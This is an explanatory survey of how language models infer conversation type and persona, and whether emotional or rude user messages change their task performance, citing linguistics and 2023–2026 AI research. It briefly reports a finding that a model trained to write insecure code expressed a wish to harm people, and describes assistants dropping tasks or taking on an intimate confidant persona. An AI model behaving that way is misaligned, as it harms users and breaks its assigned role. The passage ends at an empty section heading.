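# How language models keep to their task when a user becomes emotional

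## What happens when a user's tone and the assistant's job point to different conversations?

Companies usually give a language model a job, such as answering customers, tutoring students or repairing software, before anyone uses it. Users sometimes write while angry, frightened or ashamed, and the same message contains both the feeling and the request. The model can continue the job, set it aside, or start writing as someone other than the assistant its makers intended.

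Suppose a software company has built a coding assistant into its editor. A developer pastes in a failing test and writes: "The invoice test has been red since this morning and I can't see why. They're about to fire me. I feel worthless." The bug is small. The test expects a total of 100.00 but gets 99.99, because the code rounds each of three lines to the cent before adding them. It is harder to judge how serious the distress is, because someone could write this message while venting or while in real trouble.

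The assistant could answer in at least five ways. In a *plain fix*, it moves the rounding to the end of the sum, explains why, and ignores the rest of the message. In an *acknowledged fix*, it does the same but first writes a sentence such as "That sounds like a rotten morning, and this one is quick to repair." In a *comfort reply*, it doesn't address the invoice and instead writes about work, self-worth and how the developer is coping. A *crisis script* is a set paragraph with a helpline number and advice to seek professional help. In a *confidant reply*, the assistant no longer sounds like a coding tool and writes that it knows what failure feels like, is glad the developer came to it, and will always be there.

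| Reply | Tone | Task | Character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fix | technical, as before | continues | same assistant |
| Acknowledged fix | warmer for a sentence | continues | same assistant |
| Comfort reply | warm throughout | stops | same assistant, helping with something else |
| Crisis script | official and impersonal | stops | same assistant |
| Confidant reply | intimate | usually stops | somebody new |

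An assistant's tone, task and character can each change without the others. It could fix the rounding error while talking like a confidant, or abandon the bug and give a helpline number without any warmth. When people complain that a chatbot "got weird" with an upset user, they may mean any of these changes. None of them is a fault in itself, because the right reply depends on facts about the developer that aren't in the message.

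### Frames and footing

Long before chatbots, sociologists and linguists developed a vocabulary for such shifts, with the *frame* as its central term. Tannen and Wallat (1987), in *Interactive Frames and Knowledge Schemas in Interaction*, define a frame as a sense of what activity is going on, without which nobody could interpret an utterance or even a gesture. They borrow an example from the anthropologist Gregory Bateson, in which a monkey pushed by another monkey needs to know whether they are playing or fighting. A *task frame* is a frame for work, meaning the shared understanding of what a conversation is for and what part the assistant plays in it.

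The sociologist Erving Goffman, who built much of the theory of frames, added the idea of *footing* in *Forms of Talk* (1981). Footing is the alignment people take toward themselves and the others present, as shown in how they speak and listen. One of his examples is a bill signing at the White House, where President Nixon turned to the journalist Helen Thomas and began to comment on her appearance. Thomas, who was there as a reporter, pirouetted for him. Nixon's remark had briefly put her in a different role. Goffman attributed this to sexism and the power of presidents, but also to a more general human ability to fit a brief role inside a longer one. Thomas suspended her stance as a journalist while she turned, and could resume it afterwards.

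Goffman also thought that people who study language were too quick to treat all talk as conversation. Two mechanics working on a car may talk for twenty minutes, but a recording would make little sense to anyone who couldn't see the engine, because the job gives their words meaning. Much of what passes between a developer and a coding assistant is like this ("still red", "try the other branch"), which makes "I feel worthless" hard to interpret. The developer could be muttering as a mechanic might over an engine, expecting no reply, or could be trying to start a different kind of conversation.

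### Register, genre and the cues that signal them

A *register* is the way of speaking that goes with a situation, and it can be technical, formal, intimate or distressed. *Progress and tensions in modelling register as a semantic configuration* quotes the linguist Michael Halliday's 1978 definition of a register as the "configuration of semantic resources" that members of a culture typically associate with a type of situation. Halliday added that "a register" is only a convenient phrase, because the variation is continuous. There is therefore no exact point at which a user's swearing at a compiler becomes despair.

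Halliday's school describes a situation using three variables. *Field* is what is going on and what it is about. *Tenor* is who is taking part and how they relate to one another. *Mode* is the role language plays, including whether people speak or write. *Field, Tenor And Mode* (2016), a blog post reproducing the scheme from a later book by Halliday and Christian Matthiessen, divides tenor into institutional roles, power, familiarity (from strangers to intimates) and affect (neutral or charged).

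In this scheme, the developer's message changes only the tenor. The field is still a rounding error in an invoice, and the mode is still typing in an editor. Within the tenor, the affect has gone from neutral to charged, and the familiarity has increased, since people do not usually tell strangers that they feel worthless. The three variables are not fully independent, because a choice in one makes some choices in the others more likely. Charged, intimate talk is usually about somebody's life rather than a rounding error, so an assistant that adjusts its tenor may also shift the field.

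A *genre* is a recognisable kind of exchange with its own expected roles and moves, such as a support ticket, a therapy session or a love letter. In *Speech Genres and Other Late Essays*, the Russian theorist Mikhail Bakhtin (1986) argued that every sphere of activity develops "relatively stable types" of utterance, from the one-word answer and the military command to the many-volumed novel. People guess the genre from the first words and then expect a certain length, structure and ending. A bug report leads to a diagnosis, a patch and a closed ticket, while a confession has different moves and no such clear end. Genres also differ in how much individuality they let a speaker show, and Bakhtin put business documents and industrial signals among those that allow the least. Moving a style from one genre into another "violates or renews" the genre that receives it.

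Bakhtin also observed that complex genres absorb simple ones. A letter inside a novel keeps the form of a letter, but it bears on the real world only through the novel as a whole. Similarly, the developer's message may be a bug report that contains a confession, or the reverse. If it is a bug report, a fix with an acknowledgment is a complete answer. If it is a confession, the same reply misses the point, even if the patch is good.

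People work out which conversation they are in partly from what the anthropological linguist John Gumperz called *contextualization cues*. *Contextualization conventions* (Gumperz, 2009), a chapter first printed in 1982, starts from the hypothesis that any utterance can be understood in many ways and that people choose among them according to what they think is happening at the time. Cues help them decide what is happening. For example, a speaker's delivery can make "I love that idea" praise or sarcasm (Center for Intercultural Dialogue, *Contextualization Cues*, 2021). Cues include pitch, tempo, laughter, words and syntax.

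In *Contextualizing 'Contextualization Cues'*, the linguist Stephen Levinson (1997) compares a cue to a knot in a handkerchief, because it reminds us that there is something to work out but leaves the content to inference. Cues come in bundles, and their combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. They also tend to bring in a whole frame at once. Cues vary between subcultures, so a line that one team reads as ordinary gallows humour may alarm a newcomer.

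Typed messages lack pitch and laughter, which leaves mostly punctuation and word choice. Levinson noted that cues in vocabulary are often choices of register, so register in a written message has to convey much of what a voice otherwise would. But the developer's "I feel worthless" is also a plain statement that a reader can answer directly, and Levinson reserved the word "cue" for background signals that are hard to answer that way.

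Tannen and Wallat tell of a friend of Tannen's who was describing on the telephone how he played with a dog. He gave a sample command in the southern accent that the dog had learned to obey: "GO GIT THAT BALL!" The dog was in the room and began to run about looking for something to fetch. It had recognised play from the tone but had no way to recognise the outer frame, in which a man was telling a friend about playing with a dog.

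### A paediatrician with three audiences

Switching register between small talk and business is an ordinary skill. Goffman quotes fieldwork from Hemnesberget, in northern Norway, where residents at a clerk's desk ask after the family in the local dialect and then do their business in standard Norwegian. The paediatrician whom Tannen and Wallat studied had a harder task, because she had to serve three audiences in a single examination, including one that was not in the room.

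They studied videotapes that Georgetown University's Child Development Center had made of one family over three weeks. The child, Jody, was eight and had cerebral palsy. The doctor examined her while her mother looked on and a camera recorded the visit for trainee doctors who might watch it later. The doctor spoke to Jody in a teasing register, with swooping pitch and drawn-out vowels. She reported her findings to the camera in a flat, clipped monotone, and spoke to the mother in an ordinary conversational tone.

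The doctor examined Jody while playing with her. As she shone a light into Jody's ear, she asked whether there was a monkey in there, then announced a birdie, and Jody laughed. Her report to the camera shows that she was inspecting the ear canal and eardrum at the same time. When the mother asked a question, the doctor paused the examination to answer, keeping one hand on the child, and then went back to work. Goffman observed that people who change voice often keep the earlier alignment, "holding it in abeyance" and expecting to resume it almost at once.

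A model can respond to a user's feelings and still keep to its task in two ways. It can change its tone and carry on with the task, as in the reply that acknowledges the feeling and gives the fix. It can also leave the task for a while and come back, so even a reply that only offers comfort could keep to the task if the next message returned to the invoice.

Switching between ways of talking made the doctor's job harder. While teasingly searching Jody's stomach for peanut butter and jelly, she asked in the same voice, "Is your spleen palpable over there?" Jody giggled and said no. Each of the mother's questions also lengthened the visit, made the child more restless and forced the doctor to find her place again in a fixed sequence of checks. Reassurance did not always settle the mother's worries. She thought Jody's noisy breathing meant she was short of air, while the doctor attributed it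 to weak muscles, and the mother raised the worry again at the next opportunity and at a later meeting.

A more serious problem arose when the mother wanted to know how dangerous the malformed blood vessels in Jody's brain were. The doctor smiled, hesitated and told her that "the only danger would be from bleeding". To her colleagues she spoke fast and gravely of "sudden death, intracranial hemorrhage". When the doctor watched the tape years later, she was surprised at how mildly she had put it to the mother, who had seemed reassured by distressing news. The soothing tone had affected the information she gave. A coding assistant would do the same if it told the developer that the rounding error was nothing to worry about when the code had been undercharging customers for a month.

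The mother thought this doctor "was great". She said others "cut you off and make you feel stupid" and delivered terrible news in passing. Tannen and Wallat suggest that such doctors stick to the examination frame to escape the demands of the other frames, and they find this easy to understand. The plain fix follows the same logic. The paediatrician they studied had also looked for relief, by having parents in her private practice watch from behind a one-way mirror with paper in hand.

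Tannen and Wallat studied one doctor and one family, which is enough to show that a skilled person can change register and keep to the task, but not how often people manage it. They expected frames to work in similar ways in all face-to-face talk, and left the differences between people and settings for others to investigate.

### How a language model comes to have a job and a character

A language model is a program that computes the probability of each possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word, given the text so far. This is written P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is token number t, and the product of these terms is the probability of the whole text. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the tokens that actually came next in an enormous amount of writing. To generate text, software picks a token according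 to the probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again. Different words are likely to follow an error log than a diary entry, so the model has to use tone as well as grammar to predict well.

After pretraining, a model continues documents and has no particular tendency to answer anyone. Given the developer's message, it might produce a second paragraph of complaint or a string of replies from other forum members. *Post-training* turns it into an assistant. Developers usually begin with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model is trained further to imitate the replies in example conversations. The model then generates its own replies, which people, other models or automatic checks score, and developers adjust it to make high-scoring replies more likely. For code, the check can be as simple as running the tests. The model still produces one token at a time, but after a user's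 message the likely tokens are now those of a helpful assistant's reply.

That assistant is a *persona*, the character whose words the model produces, with its traits, knowledge and manner. Goffman's analysis of the word "speaker" helps to distinguish the character from the model. An utterance has an *animator*, who makes the sounds, an *author*, who chose the words, and a *principal*, whose position the words express. In ordinary talk one person is all three, but an actor on stage or a clerk reading out a deposition is only the animator. The parallel with a model is loose, but it helps to distinguish two of the five replies. In the crisis script, the assistant passes on words that an institution might have written, like the clerk, and remains the assistant. In the confidant reply, the model produces a different character, one that remembers its own failures and offers affection. Models have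 many such characters to draw on. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic expects its Claude models to use human concepts by default because of the role human text plays in their training, and human text is full of confidants.

A company that deploys a model narrows the persona with a *system prompt*, a set of instructions placed before the conversation and normally hidden from users. The coding assistant's might read: "You help our engineers write, test and repair code. Be brief." The job set by these instructions is the *assigned role*. Post-training teaches the model to give the instructions special weight, but the model receives them as text, in the same sequence as everything that follows. It therefore computes the first token of its reply to the developer from a sequence that contains an instruction to repair code, a test that failed because the result was 99.99 instead of 100.00,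 and a message from a person who feels worthless.

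## How does a language model infer what kind of conversation it is in?

A language model normally infers what kind of text it is continuing as part of computing the next token, not in a separate step before it answers. If a bug report says "It's been red since this morning and I can't see why," the next sentence probably mentions a function or an error message. If the same words appear in a letter about a sore eye, the next sentence probably mentions a doctor. Training strengthens whatever internal computation distinguishes the two contexts.

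The effect is easiest to see in a *base model*, which has had no post-training. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* describes it as a powerful autocomplete that learns to mimic the author of whatever text it receives. Theories differ on whether the model infers a type of document, an author or a character, but in all of them this hidden factor shapes the model's prediction.

### Inferring a document and its author

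*In-context learning* is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, the text it receives, without further training. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", OpenAI's GPT-3 puts the highest probability on "Polish", though nobody has told it that the subject is nationality. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that the model infers a hidden *concept*, meaning whatever keeps a document consistent from one sentence to the next. Here the concept is something like "short biographies, where a nationality follows a name". In their notation:

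p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) · p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

The prediction is an average of the outputs that would follow under each concept, weighted by how probable each concept is given the prompt. By Bayes' rule, each weight is proportional to how common the concept was in training, multiplied by how likely the prompt would be if the concept were correct.

Xie and colleagues then asked when a model favors the right concept over others. After n examples, the likelihood of another concept divided by that of the right one is exp(n·r), where r is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If r settles at a negative number, the other concept's weight shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate. They proved that this happens when each example provides more information about the concept than the unnatural joins between examples remove. These joins are unnatural because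 real biographies go from a nationality to an occupation and seldom jump to another person's name. A coding assistant's context also has unnatural joins, since few documents go from a company's instructions to a failing test to a confession.

The proof assumes that the language model fits its training data exactly, that a simple random process, a hidden Markov model, generated each document, and that the right concept was among those in training. Xie and colleagues supported the proof with experiments on a small synthetic dataset, in which two different kinds of neural network learned in context, provided the data had the hidden structure. Real training text is much messier. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024) lists two questions as key challenges for the account: how a model learns concepts from that text, and how a prompt leads it to the relevant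 one.

Every training document had an author with beliefs and goals, which the model never observes directly. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that a model can still infer properties of the agent likely to have written a text, and that these properties then influence what it generates. From the developer's message, it might infer an engineer who fears being fired and wants a test to pass. But in a chat, the model writes the reply as a different character. It could represent the engineer's despair accurately and still reply calmly if that character is calm.

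### Weighing tone against content

An example with invented numbers shows how tone and content could shift a model's inference in opposite directions. Suppose that, after reading the system prompt, a model assigns 95% probability to technical help and 5% to a talk with a confiding friend. The user's distressed words are 30 times as likely in the friendly talk as in technical help, but the code pasted in with them is 20 times as likely in technical help. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of technical help by 1/30 for the words and by 20 for the code.

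| Evidence so far | Odds, technical help to confiding friend | Technical help | Confiding friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 95 : 5 | 95% | 5% |
| Distressed words added | 95 : 150 | 39% | 61% |
| Code snippet added | 1,900 : 150 | 93% | 7% |

The distressed words alone overturn a strong expectation of technical help. Adding the snippet almost restores it, even though the user is just as upset, so task content can outweigh tone. The result also depends on the prior. If it were 99% instead of 95%, the same distress without the snippet would still leave the probability of technical help at 77%.

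Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested this kind of arithmetic on Meta's small model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each of five personalities, including a narcissist and somebody who believes life has no meaning, they used 1,000 statements that the personality would either endorse or reject. They showed the model up to 128 exchanges in which the assistant had answered in character, then asked whether it would say a given statement. With more exchanges, the probability of another in-character answer rose slowly, then steeply around the halfway mark, and then levelled off. Bayesian updating produces this S-shape because each piece of evidence adds to the logarithm of the odds. The team's formula predicted the model's probabilities on held-out data with a correlation of 0.98.

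That is a very close fit, but those earlier exchanges were much clearer evidence than a user's mood, because they showed the assistant speaking as somebody else. Each additional example also counted for less than the one before. In the fitted formula, N examples count as N raised to a power below one. If that power were one half (another invented number), four equally distressed messages would count as two and multiply the odds by 900 instead of 810,000.

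The result also depends on which kinds of conversation are on the list. Suppose the 95% for technical help consists of 90% with a calm user and 5% with an upset one, and that an upset developer or a confiding friend is 30 times as likely as a calm developer to use the distressed words. The odds of a calm developer, an upset developer and a confiding friend become 90 : 150 : 150. The two kinds of technical help then have a combined probability of 62% before any code appears, compared with 39% in the two-way version. Nobody can determine a real model's list from its training data, so nobody can say in advance which version describes the model better.

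Multiplying the two ratios also assumed that distress and code turn up independently within each type of conversation, which is probably false. People who paste failing tests into forums often curse at them, so cursing is weaker evidence of a confession when it appears alongside code. The bundled cues Levinson describes in human talk aren't independent either.

### Which character answers?

The arithmetic so far concerns the kind of conversation, not which character the model plays in it. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan and colleagues (2023) argue that a chatbot maintains a distribution over all the characters consistent with the conversation so far, rather than committing to one well-defined role in advance. Like a performer in improvised theatre, it narrows the possibilities as the dialogue goes on, with each sampled token ruling out some characters.

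After the developer's message, the model might reply as a terse engineer, a kind colleague or an intimate friend. Opening with "The rounding happens too early" makes the friend unlikely, while "Oh, I know that feeling" makes a coding tool unlikely, and the rest of the reply tends to follow from the opening. This account predicts that the same message can get different characters on different tries, and that a reply's first words strongly affect which one appears. It also suggests that the confidant reply's claim to know what failure feels like may be role play. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), a later paper by Shanahan, describes simple chatbots' professed desires as "mere" role play.

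In *the void* (2025), the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist discusses how little anyone has settled about the character that developers want a model to play. In a reply to readers, nostalgebraist wrote that most of the noticeable qualities of today's assistants either were chosen early on, perhaps thoughtlessly, or arose as models filled in details that nobody had specified. One reader compared the model's job to co-writing a dialogue in which you play an alien called a xyzzy. You know about the xyzzy's planet and the things it commonly says, but not what it would say if somebody teased it, so you make something up and build on that.

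A coding assistant may be in the same position when a user writes "I feel worthless", because its training probably includes many conversations about rounding errors and far fewer with developers about to lose their jobs. If the void account is right, the model fills this gap with patterns from human writing, and its behavior should be most erratic in the situations that post-training covered least.

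Another commenter on *the void*, evhub, objected that post-training has a much stronger effect than such leftovers from pre-training. In evhub's toy example with one good and one bad persona, extra pre-training text might shift their relative weight by a couple of bits, or a factor of about four, while post-training applies pressure many orders of magnitude stronger. A reply pointed out that this pressure only removes characters that misbehave during training, and that many different characters would remain. Both can be right about the upset developer, because enough training examples of upset users would determine which character the model plays, but several would still fit if those examples were missing.

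A commenter in the same thread raises the more basic objection that a model may not be guessing about the text at all after reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that makes high-scoring replies more likely. The commenter's example is a model that such training has pushed into ending every story with a wedding party. It no longer has to estimate where a story is heading and can prepare for the wedding instead. An assistant trained hard enough on software tasks might likewise treat everything as a software task, in which case the odds in the worked example would stay the same whatever the user's tone.

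Marks, Lindsey and Olah, three researchers at Anthropic, bring several of these ideas together in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). They say that a model learns to simulate many characters during pre-training, and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. In their view, someone talking to a chatbot is mostly talking to this character, so the character's traits should predict what the chatbot does. They credit the general idea to others, including Andreas, Shanahan and nostalgebraist.

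Marks and colleagues cite evidence that a model can infer a speaker and a period from vocabulary alone. After researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, it began to answer other questions as if it were living in the 19th century, for instance by saying that the United States had 38 states. A model trained to insert security holes into code expressed a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. Marks and colleagues explain both results by asking what sort of character would produce the training text. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found in *The Assistant Axis* that the main directions separating characters inside one model were nearly identical before and after post-training, which supports the idea that assistants draw on characters learned before post-training.

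A reader of the LessWrong posting of *the persona selection model* complained that the theory explains results after the fact. The reader argued that most insecure code comes from careless rather than malicious programmers, so the theory could equally have predicted that training on such code would not change the model's character. A co-author replied that the training examples inserted vulnerabilities for no apparent reason, unlike ordinary carelessness. The reader disputed this but agreed that the bird result was harder to dismiss.

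That dispute and the developer's case are both about base rates. If most people who paste a failing test and call themselves worthless want the test fixed, a well-calibrated model should lean towards fixing it. Under the persona selection model, the reply also depends on the Assistant's traits. A very warm Assistant might drop the bug to offer comfort while remaining the same character. The theory explains this comfort reply more easily than the confidant reply, which would require the model to move to a different persona. On Shanahan's account, that move looks easy because the model never settled on one persona. Nostalgebraist attributes the move to missing specification, which greater capability may not fix. *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)* describes nostalgebraist's impression that assistants have become less coherent as characters while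 growing more capable.

### Do models take on a partner's style?

If a model infers its role from the surrounding text, its partner's writing style should affect its own. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, measured this by having models debate each other for 20 turns on 20 controversial topics. They first paired each model with a copy of itself to see where its style would end up without another model's influence. They used software to convert each response into a list of 384 numbers, so that similar responses lay close together, and subtracted the average for each topic. Each model settled in its own region. On a squared-distance measure, the gap between a model's endpoints and those of the nearest other model was 1.5 to 4.1 times the spread of its own endpoints.

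They then paired different models and measured how far each had moved from its usual endpoint towards its partner's. Claude Haiku moved its partners a lot but moved little itself, and its partners picked up habits such as commenting on the conversation. GPT-4.1 nano was especially easy to move.

How much a partner's style affects a model depends on the model, and a model with a strong default style can keep it. The partners here were other models debating public policy. A frightened customer writes differently and may influence a model more or less than they did. A model can also match its partner's style and still do its task, as the debaters did when they picked up each other's habits and kept debating.

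### Emotions inside the model

Researchers can also look for signs of a user's feelings in a model's *activations*, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. The model computes them in a sequence of layers, each building on the one before. A *probe* is a simple formula that estimates some property, such as sadness, from those numbers.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, built such probes for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, averaged the activations for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all emotions. They call the resulting direction for each emotion an *emotion vector*. On a large collection of other documents and chats, each vector activated most strongly on text that illustrated its emotion. They stress that none of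 this implies the model feels anything.

The model's emotion vectors respond to the situation as well as the wording. In one test, a cheerful user says some Tylenol has taken all the pain away and asks for help getting more. When the researchers changed only the dose, from 1,000 milligrams to a dangerous 8,000, the "terrified" vector became more active in the later layers, even though the user sounded just as happy.

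Tone can also affect how a model represents the content that follows. Another prompt said that a marriage had been "really hard" or "really good" lately, then described an anniversary party in identical words. Early layers represented the party description almost identically in both versions. In later layers, the representation of happiness differed throughout the description, and the difference was very pronounced just before the reply began. A developer's despair might similarly affect how the model represents the code pasted below it.

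To separate the user's emotion from the reply's, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight messages that called for a reply in a different tone, such as one from somebody fired without warning after fifteen years. They compared activations at the end of the user's message with those at the last token before the reply, the colon after "Assistant". The two were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.11). Activations at the colon predicted the emotion of the reply's first 20 tokens much better than those at the end of the user's message did (correlations of 0.87 and 0.59). The "loving" vector rose at the colon in all eight cases. The reply to the fired employee began by calling it a rough situation and then went straight on to "A few thoughts".

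Eight messages is a small sample, but a separate experiment supports the same conclusion. In dialogues where each speaker had a different emotion, the model represented the current speaker's emotion and the other speaker's along nearly unrelated directions. The same directions worked when "Person 1" and "Person 2" replaced "Human" and "Assistant", so they seem to come from modelling conversations in general. The direction for the other speaker's emotion also partly represented how the current speaker might react. A model with these separate representations can represent a user's panic without adopting it.

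A model can also read a message full of technical vocabulary as a possible sign that the user is in trouble. In one of the company's test transcripts, a user sent what looked like a bug report, but the jargon made no sense. It described an algorithm that returned "blue values instead of numerical" ones. In its written reasoning, the model considered whether the user's thinking was disorganised, while the "afraid" vector was active. It still kept to the task, deciding to find out what the user was actually working on, and the "loving" vector became more active.

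These emotion vectors can change what a model favours. The researchers had the model choose between pairs of activities and gave each activity an Elo score, the kind of rating used for chess players. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised the activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. The experiment doesn't show whether a user's distress changes these representations enough to pull an assistant off its task, and neither would a high reading on a "sad" probe.

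*They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) shows that a model can recognise what a user wants without acting on it. Kwon trained probes to detect whether a sender wants something recognised or evaluated. For example, someone who shows you a finished project may be hoping for congratulations or criticism. The probes worked in all six models tested, from four families, and in their base versions. They could also distinguish a wish for support from a wish for help, which is close to the ambiguity in the developer's message. Yet by default, three of the six models did not act on the distinction between recognition and evaluation, even though their activations contained it. Within a model, the probes could read the intent several layers before it began to affect the output.

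Kwon's behavioural tests show that a model's failure to respond to a feeling is poor evidence that it missed the feeling. The tests covered only recognition and evaluation, so they don't show how often a model detects that a user wants support and continues with the task anyway. Kwon also found an internal direction that connects the inferred intent to the output, but at the strength needed to restore the missing behaviour, the inferred intent could override an explicit request. A coding assistant with that problem might console a developer who had plainly asked for a patch.

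## Does an emotional message make the model worse at the task it contains?

The simplest test is to add an emotional sentence to an otherwise unchanged problem and check whether the model still gets the answer right. Researchers have done this many times since 2023, mostly with exam-style questions that have one correct answer. Average accuracy usually changes very little. The exceptions matter more for an assistant with a task to complete, because in the clearest of them the model sometimes stopped answering the question.

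### Pleading with the model

Early studies tested whether emotional language could improve a model's performance. In *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) wrote 11 encouraging or pressing sentences, such as "This is very important to my career", and added them to ordinary prompts. They tested this method, EmotionPrompt, on 45 tasks with six models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, and reported relative improvements of 8% on one set of tasks and 115% on a harder set.

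The underlying scores are less impressive. On the easier set, the models averaged 51.65 with plain prompts and 51.98 with emotional ones. The average reached 55.24 only when Li and colleagues took the best of the 11 sentences for each task. Taking the best of 11 would raise the score even if the sentences had no effect, because some would score higher by chance. GPT-4's average fell from 80.75 to 78.96. Scores rose more when the prompt also contained five worked examples, from 47.97 to 50.02.

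On the harder set, where 0 means random guessing and 100 means the level of a human expert, the average score rose from 10.16 to 10.61. Percentage increases can mislead when scores are this low. Llama 2's score rose from 0.06 to 1.56, which is 26 times as high but still close to random guessing.

### Six emotions in front of the same question

The EmotionPrompt sentences mostly encourage the model to do well, whereas upset users express their own feelings. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested first-person sentences expressing happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise. GPT-4o wrote a sentence of five to eight words for each question, and the team placed it before the unchanged text. For instance, a question about saving for a vacation began with "I'm seriously freaking out about this decision!" The team ran three models, Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3-70B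 and DeepSeek-V3.2, on six benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) covering arithmetic, medicine, reading, common sense, general reasoning and social situations.

Adding an emotional sentence hardly changed most scores. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, DeepSeek got 94.97% right without an emotional sentence and between 94.62% and 95.42% with one at the start. Moving the sentence to the middle or end of the problem also made little difference. Paraphrasing the problem lowered accuracy much more, in Llama's worst case from 95.00% to 87.18%.

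Zhao and colleagues then checked whether their emotional sentences were too weak or too artificial. On medical questions, changing "I am afraid" to "I am extremely afraid" had only a small further effect. Sentences written by human volunteers, tested on 219 medical questions, gave much the same results as those written by GPT-4o. In *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity in Shaping Large Language Model Behavior*, Patel, Liang and colleagues (2026) also found almost no change in GPT-4o mini's accuracy when the added text was angry or insecure, and a gain of about 2% at most when it was encouraging. They ran no significance tests, so that gain may be noise.

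Scores varied most on SocialIQA, a benchmark about people's motives and reactions, where the same emotion could help one model and hurt another. A model could easily take a sentence about feelings as part of the story when a question asks why someone behaved as they did, whereas the same sentence has no bearing on an arithmetic problem.

### Rudeness and politeness

Rude messages also express emotion, but they are aimed at the model and reveal little about the user's situation. *Should We Respect LLMs?* (2024) compared eight levels of politeness in English, Chinese and Japanese. Impolite prompts often led to poor performance, and excessive flattery did not reliably help.

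In 2025, Dobariya and Kumar found that GPT-4o scored higher with very rude prompts (84.8%) than with very polite ones (80.8%). Their test had only 50 questions, so the gap was two questions. *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2026) reports a new run of a 50-question test in February 2026, in which the scores were 82.6% and 82.2%.

Dobariya and Kumar also ran a larger test with 570 questions and seven tones, from flattery to death threats. The gap between the best and worst tone was about two points for GPT-4o and one for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but 11 for GPT-5-nano and 12 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. GPT-5-nano scored 82.4% with neutral prompts and 71.2% with threats. Flash Lite did best with polite requests (73.0%) and worst with flattery (60.5%). They suggest that tone may switch a model between modes of reasoning, but they call this speculative.

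The models in that experiment had to reply with a single letter and no explanation. Kumar and Dobariya (2026) told the same four models to reason step by step in a follow-up, *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, and the gap between tones fell below three points for all of them. Working through the problem may have made the opening insult matter less. But they had also rewritten the insults and compliments, which could also explain the smaller gap.

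In *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025) put "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" before questions in six subjects. The rude wording significantly reduced accuracy only in some humanities subjects, and only for GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Scout, not Gemini 2.0 Flash. The effect largely disappeared when they pooled the subjects.

*No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) looked at open-ended answers from five models in three languages. Polite prompts improved average quality by up to 11%, but the best style was courteous or direct in English, deferential in Hindi and assertive in Spanish. The quality score includes conciseness, readability and toxicity, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a more accurate answer.

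### Longer answers and higher bills

Tone affects the length of answers more than their accuracy. Providers usually charge by the token, so longer answers cost more. Kumar and Dobariya found that GPT-4o's answers averaged 223 tokens after a rude prompt and 291 after a flattering one. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's averages ranged from 1,222 tokens after a neutral prompt to 2,195 after a polite one.

Some of this difference probably comes from the prompts' instructions rather than their emotion. The rude prompt included "Do not waste my time or give any extra text", and the very rude one also demanded an answer without commentary, so a model that wrote less was following instructions. Even the neutral prompt asked for a single letter, while the polite one asked the model to consider the question carefully.

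Other studies differ on whether replies get shorter or longer. Mehta and colleagues describe one study in which ChatGPT gave shorter, less positive answers to impolite prompts, and another, with simulated conversations about cooking, in which impolite users got wordy answers that conveyed information less efficiently. The extra length in a reply to an upset user could be sympathy, a more careful explanation or padding, and a token count can't distinguish them.

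### What a small average can hide

In an additional GSM8K test by Zhao and colleagues, an angry opening sentence reduced the accuracy of another model, GPT-OSS, from 94.67% to 92.87%. The model could be reasoning slightly worse about every angry message, or it could be handling 98 in 100 as before and abandoning the problem in the other two.

Suppose a model's accuracy on calm messages is p, and it abandons a share q of emotional messages, whatever their difficulty. Its score on emotional messages is then p × (1 − q). If p is 94.67%, abandoning 1.9% of them would lower the score to 92.87%. Nothing suggests that GPT-OSS did this, but we can't rule it out from the average. Among a company's 10,000 upset customers, this kind of failure would leave about 190 without an answer, while the rest would notice nothing.

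Gains on some questions can also cancel out losses on others. Zhao and colleagues trained a small network, EmotionRL, to choose which of the six emotions to put before each question. On five benchmarks, it matched or beat the average result from using one fixed emotion throughout. This suggests that an emotion's effect varies from question to question in a partly predictable way, even where the overall average is near zero. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found that politeness sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, and that it was hard to predict which would happen on a particular question.

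Multiple-choice tests leave a model little room to do anything but answer the question. Cai and colleagues told their models to reply with only a letter, as did Dobariya and Kumar. A reply in that format can't express warmth, give a helpline number or sound like a confidant. Of the five possible replies to the developer with the invoice bug, only the plain fix has an equivalent here. If a model ignored the format and wrote a paragraph of comfort, accuracy alone would not distinguish that from a wrong letter.

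### A medical question that became a crisis call

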